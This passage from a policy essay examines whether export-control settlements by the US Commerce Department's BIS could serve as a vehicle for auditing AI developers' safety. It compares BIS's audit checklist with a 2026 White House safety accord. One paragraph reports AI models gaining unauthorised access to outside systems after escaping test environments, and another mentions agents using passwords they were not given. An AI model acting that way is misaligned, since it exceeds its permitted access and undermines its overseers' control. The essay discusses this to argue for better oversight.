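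If an intruder steals model weights and takes them out of the country, the intruder is the exporter and the developer is the victim. Cadence's case was different because the company had left its former customers' accounts open, and those customers downloaded files it was offering. A developer that forgot to close a listed company's account could face the same charge.

BIS might still have an argument against a developer that discovered an intruder and knowingly left the weights exposed, because the EAR forbid a company to "permit" a violation. Ordinary carelessness would probably not count as permitting one.

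A theft might also involve no violation of export law. If the weights are EAR99 and the thief is a private hacker in China with no prohibited use in mind, the transfer may not need a licence. The hacker would have committed other crimes, but BIS would have little basis for charging the developer and ordering an audit. This seriously limits the use of export settlements to improve security at AI companies, because theft is one of the main ways a closed model could reach a hostile government.

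### Objections to controlling weights

The exemption for published weights was the biggest gap in the 2025 rule. The EAR do not cover most technology and software published without restrictions on further sharing. A developer that needed a licence from BIS to give its weights to a hospital in Brazil could have posted them online without one, where anyone, including the Chinese military, could download them.

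BIS reasonably replied that the rule controlled weights that developers had chosen to keep secret, and that a company that has spent heavily on training has a strong commercial reason not to give the weights away. Once weights are public, a licence requirement can't make them secret again.

BIS also relied on a 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another part of the Commerce Department. To deal with risks from open models, NTIA recommended independent or government audits of certain closed models, mandatory where legal authority exists. It considered closed models a good guide to what open ones would later be able to do. The audits would examine the model itself, whether or not anyone exported it.

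BIS could try to narrow the exemption for publication. It already controls some files for making guns with 3D printers and similar machines, even after someone posts them online. Weights resemble those files in that people use them to make a machine do something and rarely read them.

That would raise a much stronger free-speech objection. In the 1990s, researchers sued over export rules that stopped them from publishing encryption code. A federal appeals court held in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court then withdrew that ruling so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before it could rule again. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

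It is unclear how far this protects weights. Programmers can read source code, but nobody can learn much by reading a model's billions of numbers. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a court accepted that code is speech but still let the government restrict its function, which in that case was unlocking DVDs. A developer could reply that researchers study weights to learn how models work, and publish them so that others can check their results.

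The 2025 rule mostly avoided this dispute because it let anyone publish model weights. A company that wants to send secret weights to its own servers abroad is doing business much more than it is joining a public debate, so courts would probably be less sympathetic to it than they were to the encryption researchers.

Critics could also argue that controls on model weights harm open research. The 2025 rule's direct effect would have been small, since it covered only unpublished frontier models, and BIS said it would not affect the vast majority of AI technology. But some useful research needs access to closed weights. A safety researcher at an Indian university who wanted to study the internals of a leading American model would have faced a presumption of denial, and even visiting the developer's office might have required a licence. BIS could have fixed this with an exception for vetted researchers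 in secure facilities, a small change compared with the exceptions it made for business.

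## What an export audit would show about AI safety

The government could learn a lot from an export audit about who receives an AI developer's technology, but very little about whether that technology is safe, because the audit wouldn't require anyone to test a model.

The audits at Seagate, Applied Materials and Cadence cover anything from compliance with one section of the regulations to everything the company exports, but none covers how a product behaves once the customer has it. BIS told all three companies to follow the same template, which is therefore the best guide to what an auditor at an AI company would do.

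### BIS's audit module

The template is a ten-page checklist at the back of BIS's *Export Compliance Guidelines*, a handbook from January 2017. BIS still recommends it on its *Export Compliance Toolkit* web page for exporters. For each item, the auditor marks whether the company already does it, should add it, should revise it or doesn't need it. BIS designed the checklist to help companies build a compliance programme, so it has no pass mark and no minimum number of transactions to check.

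| Part of the module | What the auditor looks for | What this would show at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Management commitment | A senior executive's signed statement that the company will make no illegal sales | Whether leaders support export compliance |
| Risk assessment and licensing | Correct classification of each item, screening of customers, and a "hold" that stops suspicious orders | Who can get its chips, design files or model weights |
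| Records | Licences, invoices and shipping papers kept for at least five years, and a log of visitors | What it sent abroad, and to whom |
| Training | Lessons suited to each job, with attendance logs | Whether staff know the export rules |
| Audits | A regular schedule, and a way to deal with auditors' conflicts of interest | Whether the same export problems keep coming back |
| Violations | Anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation, and rules for telling the government | Whether staff can safely report an illegal export |
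| Compliance manual | Written procedures that the company reviews every year | Whether the paperwork is current |

For many checklist items, the auditor only has to confirm that a written procedure exists, which doesn't show that employees follow it. BIS does advise auditors to interview staff at all levels and compare what staff do with the manual. In Cadence's order, BIS also required the audits to assess whether the company had complied with the regulations, which the checklist alone would not establish.

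An audit using the module would have caught some of the problems at Cadence. The module's list of warning signs includes a customer whose financial information is missing from the usual commercial sources. Cadence's credit manager reported finding no entry in two commercial credit databases for CSCC, the alias of the Chinese military university. But the checklist has no specific item on customers' download accounts, so an auditor who followed it exactly could have missed the gap that let Huawei keep downloading software.

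The auditor may check a sample of transactions, and a small sample could easily miss violations. If 10 of a company's 5,000 exports in a year were illegal, an auditor who checked 100 exports at random would have only about an 18% chance of finding any of them, and would need to check about 1,300 for a 95% chance. Starting with large new customers would probably improve the odds, but BIS leaves that choice to the auditor.

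BIS wants auditors to have "complete autonomy" to identify problems, but tells them to share their findings with the business units before finalising the report, partly to "ensure buy in". This is sensible when a company wants to improve its own procedures, and it helps to correct factual errors. In an audit for the government, it also gives the people under review a chance to soften the report. In its checklist, BIS suggests outside audits only "if possible/available".

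### What an AI developer's auditor would need to examine

The White House accord on AI safety, which six companies signed in September 2026, gives a rough idea of what oversight of a developer should include. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), developers should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. This monitoring should cover risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Developers should also make sure their models do not hack into other systems.

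An overseer would probably also want to know whether the developer protects its model weights, how it decides to release a model, and whether it keeps to its published safety framework. (A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.) An export audit would cover some of these matters much better than others:

| Matter | Would an export audit cover it? | Why |
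|---|---|---|
| Customers | Yes | Licence requirements depend on who they are |
| Chip locations | Yes, for chips the company exports or runs abroad | Moving a chip or changing its use can require a licence |
| Foreign access to controlled technology | Yes | Access can count as an export |
| Security of model weights | Possibly | Most weights have no export category of their own |
| Access logs | Possibly | They help to show who obtained controlled files |
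| Customers' large training runs | Possibly | A cloud company's logs show their size but not their purpose |
| Dangerous-capability tests | No | No current export rule depends on the results |
| A model's behaviour | No | The rules cover where a model goes |
| Release decisions | No | Published weights are mostly outside the rules |
| Adherence to a safety framework | No | The framework is not an export rule |

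The matters at the top of the table have some value for safety, because an export audit could help keep powerful AI away from hostile governments and known weapons programmes. The module includes a check for customers who plan to make chemical or biological weapons, but the auditor would examine the customer's plans rather than the model's abilities. A developer whose model could help any stranger make a dangerous virus could still pass if it screened its business customers properly.

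An auditor might examine the security of model weights, depending on where the company kept them. BIS expects a company that has controlled technology and employs foreign nationals to write a technology control plan, which covers physical security, information security and personnel screening. If a developer stored its weights on the same systems as controlled chip designs, an auditor who tested how well the designs were protected would also learn something about the security of the weights. But if the weights needed no licence, the company could leave them out of the plan.

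An export auditor would use access logs to see whether anyone in a restricted country had opened a controlled file. The same logs might also show a safety auditor whether an AI agent had used a password it was not supposed to have, but an export auditor has no reason to look for that.

A cloud company's logs could show that a customer had used 5,000 chips for three months. This would help a government identify who was training large models, though the logs would not show what the customer had trained its model to do.

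Recent incidents show that an export audit would leave out much that matters for safety. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems after reaching the internet from test environments, Mascellino writes, and OpenAI and Meta have disclosed testing incidents of their own. A safety auditor should want to know how each of these incidents happened, but an export auditor would have little reason to investigate unless a model had sent controlled technology abroad.

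An export audit would be even less suited to reviewing release decisions. Publishing a model's weights is one of the most important decisions a developer makes because it is hard to undo, but it also takes the weights largely outside the export rules, so an auditor would have less to check.

BIS could bring dangerous-capability tests into export audits by controlling models according to how much they could help someone make a weapon. Developers would then need test results to classify their models, and auditors would need to review those results. BIS already controls chips by their performance, so sellers have to know how fast their chips are, and for some sales to China a laboratory now checks their speed. The abandoned 2025 rule instead controlled models by the amount of computation used to train them, which an auditor could have verified from the developer's records without testing the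 model.

### Could a settlement go further?

The Export Control Reform Act lists three civil sanctions that BIS can impose: a fine, the loss of export licences and a ban on exporting. Audits are not on the list, so BIS gets them when companies agree to them, or by making them a condition of a licence or of suspending a harsher sanction. In principle, a company could also agree to audits of its AI safety work.

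The law is not very clear about how closely such terms must relate to the violation. In *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a consent decree, a settlement that a judge approves, can go beyond what the court could have ordered after a trial, but must stay within the general scope of the case and further the aims of the law behind it. No judge approves BIS's orders, so they are not consent decrees, but an unusual term would be easier to defend if it met the same standard.

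Criminal cases have somewhat firmer limits. Federal law requires a judge's optional conditions of probation to be reasonably related to the offence, the offender or the purposes of sentencing. In 2008 Craig Morford, then the acting deputy attorney general, told prosecutors that a monitor's duties should be no broader than necessary to reduce the risk of the company repeating its misconduct.

Suppose a developer forgets to close a customer's account after BIS adds the customer to the Entity List, and the customer downloads the weights of an advanced model. BIS could easily justify an audit of all the developer's accounts. It could also justify having an outside firm test how well the developer protects its weights, since poor access controls caused the violation.

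Testing the model for dangerous capabilities is harder to justify, but there is an argument for it. When BIS sets a penalty, it considers the harm to the aims of the controls, and it can't judge that harm without knowing what the customer obtained. This is a decent argument for testing the leaked model once, but a much weaker one for testing every model the company builds in the next five years, and it gives BIS almost no basis for deciding which models the company may release.

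BIS has already agreed to settlement terms that go well beyond the original misconduct. Cadence's illegal exports went to a few customers in China and Russia, but its audits cover its exports to every country. ZTE had to replace its board. However, these terms served export compliance, and none of the orders in the earlier cases made a company meet standards from another field.

In its order against Cadence, BIS made the company's export licences conditional on compliance with its plea agreement, which prosecutors supervise. BIS could similarly make an AI developer's licences conditional on a separate safety agreement with a government body that tests AI models. That body would judge whether the developer had kept its promises, so BIS would not need its own AI experts.

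The other way is through probation. In its plea agreement with the Department of Justice, Cadence promised to break no federal, state or local law. If an AI developer made the same promise, and a state law required it to follow its safety framework, a serious departure from the framework could also breach its federal probation. This would apply only after a conviction and only for a few years, but prosecutors would not need to write any terms about AI.

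A company facing the loss of its exports might well accept wider terms, but it would probably fight hard over vague ones. Under Cadence's plea, the government alone decides whether a breach is material. A company can accept that when its duty is to screen customers, because it knows roughly what good screening looks like. Promising to test its models "adequately" would be a much bigger risk.

Courts would offer limited protection against terms that went too far. Companies give up most of their rights to challenge a settlement when they sign it, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from much of the usual judicial review of federal agencies. This makes ambitious safety terms, such as required tests for biological weapons, more likely to survive. It should also worry people who support those terms, because the government could use another settlement to demand changes in how a model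 answers political questions.

### BIS's leverage and its limits

The best argument for using export settlements is that BIS already has the power to make them, so Congress would not have to pass a new law. Companies that depend on exports or on controlled chips also take BIS's threats seriously. A company that ignored an audit BIS had made a condition of its licences could lose the right to sell its products abroad, while ignoring a voluntary safety commitment might bring some bad publicity.

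However, BIS would often audit the wrong companies. A settlement follows an export violation, and whether a company commits one has little to do with how dangerous its models are. A developer that runs its models in American data centres and sells access over the internet exports very little, so it has few chances to break the rules. It could be reckless about safety for years without giving BIS a reason to investigate, while a more careful competitor could be audited for misreading a rule about shipping servers.

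BIS also has a small staff for the work it already does. Congress gave it about $191 million for fiscal 2024 to handle licensing, rule-writing and enforcement for every industry, less than Applied Materials later paid in its settlement. Seagate and Cadence both send their audit reports to BIS's enforcement office in San Jose, and a developer in San Francisco would probably do the same. The agents there investigate illegal exports and may be very good at spotting a front company, but the office has no obvious reason to employ someone who can judge the quality of a test for dangerous capabilities.

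Keeping developers' audit reports confidential would make weak tests harder to catch, because outside researchers couldn't point out the ones BIS had missed. The government has kept the reports from Cadence's probation and ZTE's monitor confidential, and it would have an even better reason to withhold a report that described how to get a model to help with a weapon. BIS could perhaps publish a summary of what the auditor tested, without the dangerous details.

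Politics could distort enforcement. A company with good connections may hope for the kind of help ZTE got from President Trump, while one the government dislikes could be treated more harshly. Large exporters make mistakes fairly often, and BIS has wide discretion over which ones to pursue and what terms to seek. Audits that depend on such decisions are an unreliable basis for safety rules that ought to apply equally to every developer.

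### Do monitors and audits change what companies do?

There is little good evidence about corporate monitors. The Government Accountability Office's *Corporate Crime* (2009) examined Justice Department agreements that let companies avoid prosecution, some of which required monitors, and found that the department had no measures for judging whether the agreements were effective. Comparing monitored companies with others would not settle whether monitors work, because prosecutors tend to impose them on the companies they trust least.

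The evidence on audits is better, and the most relevant study comes from Gujarat, India, where plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Each plant usually chose and paid its own auditor. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy.

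Under the usual system, auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors in the reformed system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report.

This is a bad sign for BIS's current approach. Seagate chose and paid its outside consultant, much as the Gujarat factories did, and the audits that companies do of themselves are even less independent. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. But BIS could copy all of them by assigning auditors from an approved list, having companies pay into a fund, and repeating a sample of the checks itself.

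The results may not fully apply to AI audits. An inspector can return to a chimney and measure it again, which makes a false report easy to expose. Some parts of an AI audit can be checked the same way, because a second team can run the same test on the same model. It is much harder to recheck a judgment about whether a Singaporean customer was honest.

More checking does not always help. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by Duflo and colleagues, describes a related experiment in which Gujarat's regulator inspected some plants about twice as often as others. Compliance improved only slightly, because the regulator had already been focusing on the worst polluters and the extra visits mostly went to plants it was unlikely to punish. If BIS required more audits but rarely acted on the results, compliance might also improve little.

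Audits can have lasting effects when they find errors. Advani, Elming and Shaw (2023) found in *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* that British taxpayers chosen at random for audit reported more tax for at least five years afterward. The increase came only from people whose returns had contained errors, and it faded over time. Tax officials did these audits, so the study is not direct evidence about companies that audit themselves. But it suggests that an audit won't change much unless the auditor is good enough to find mistakes.

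### The auditors under the White House accord

The six companies that signed the White House accord (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors who would examine safety directly. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company must hire its auditor and form an internal safety team by December 31, 2026.

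Here is how these auditors compare with the audits that BIS required of Cadence:

| | Cadence's audits for BIS | Audits under the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Compliance with export rules | Whether controls on what models can do, and how they behave, are working |
| Auditor | The company itself | An outside auditor or evaluator that the company hires |
| Who receives the report | BIS | An independent committee of the company's board |
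| Deadline for the report | March 2027 and March 2028 | None |
| If the company does not comply | It could lose its export licences | No legal penalty |

The accord's auditors will therefore examine the right subject, but the government has no guaranteed way to see or act on what they find. President Trump called the accord morally binding, according to Mascellino, but it creates no new legal requirements. Its wording is also loose in places. For example, the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

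The order of the deadlines is also a little odd. The companies are due to hire auditors a month before their January 31 deadline to put minimum standards for their safety controls in place. They will probably have to choose auditors before settling what the auditors should measure them against. A good auditor could help improve the standards, but it would then be reviewing controls it had helped design.

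BIS could make the accord's audits harder to ignore. If one of the six companies broke the export rules, BIS could ask it in a settlement to keep its safety auditor for several years and send the auditor's reports to the government. The company would already be paying for the audit, so it might accept this more readily than a new audit. BIS would still have to explain how the reports related to the violation, and would need another agency's help to understand them.
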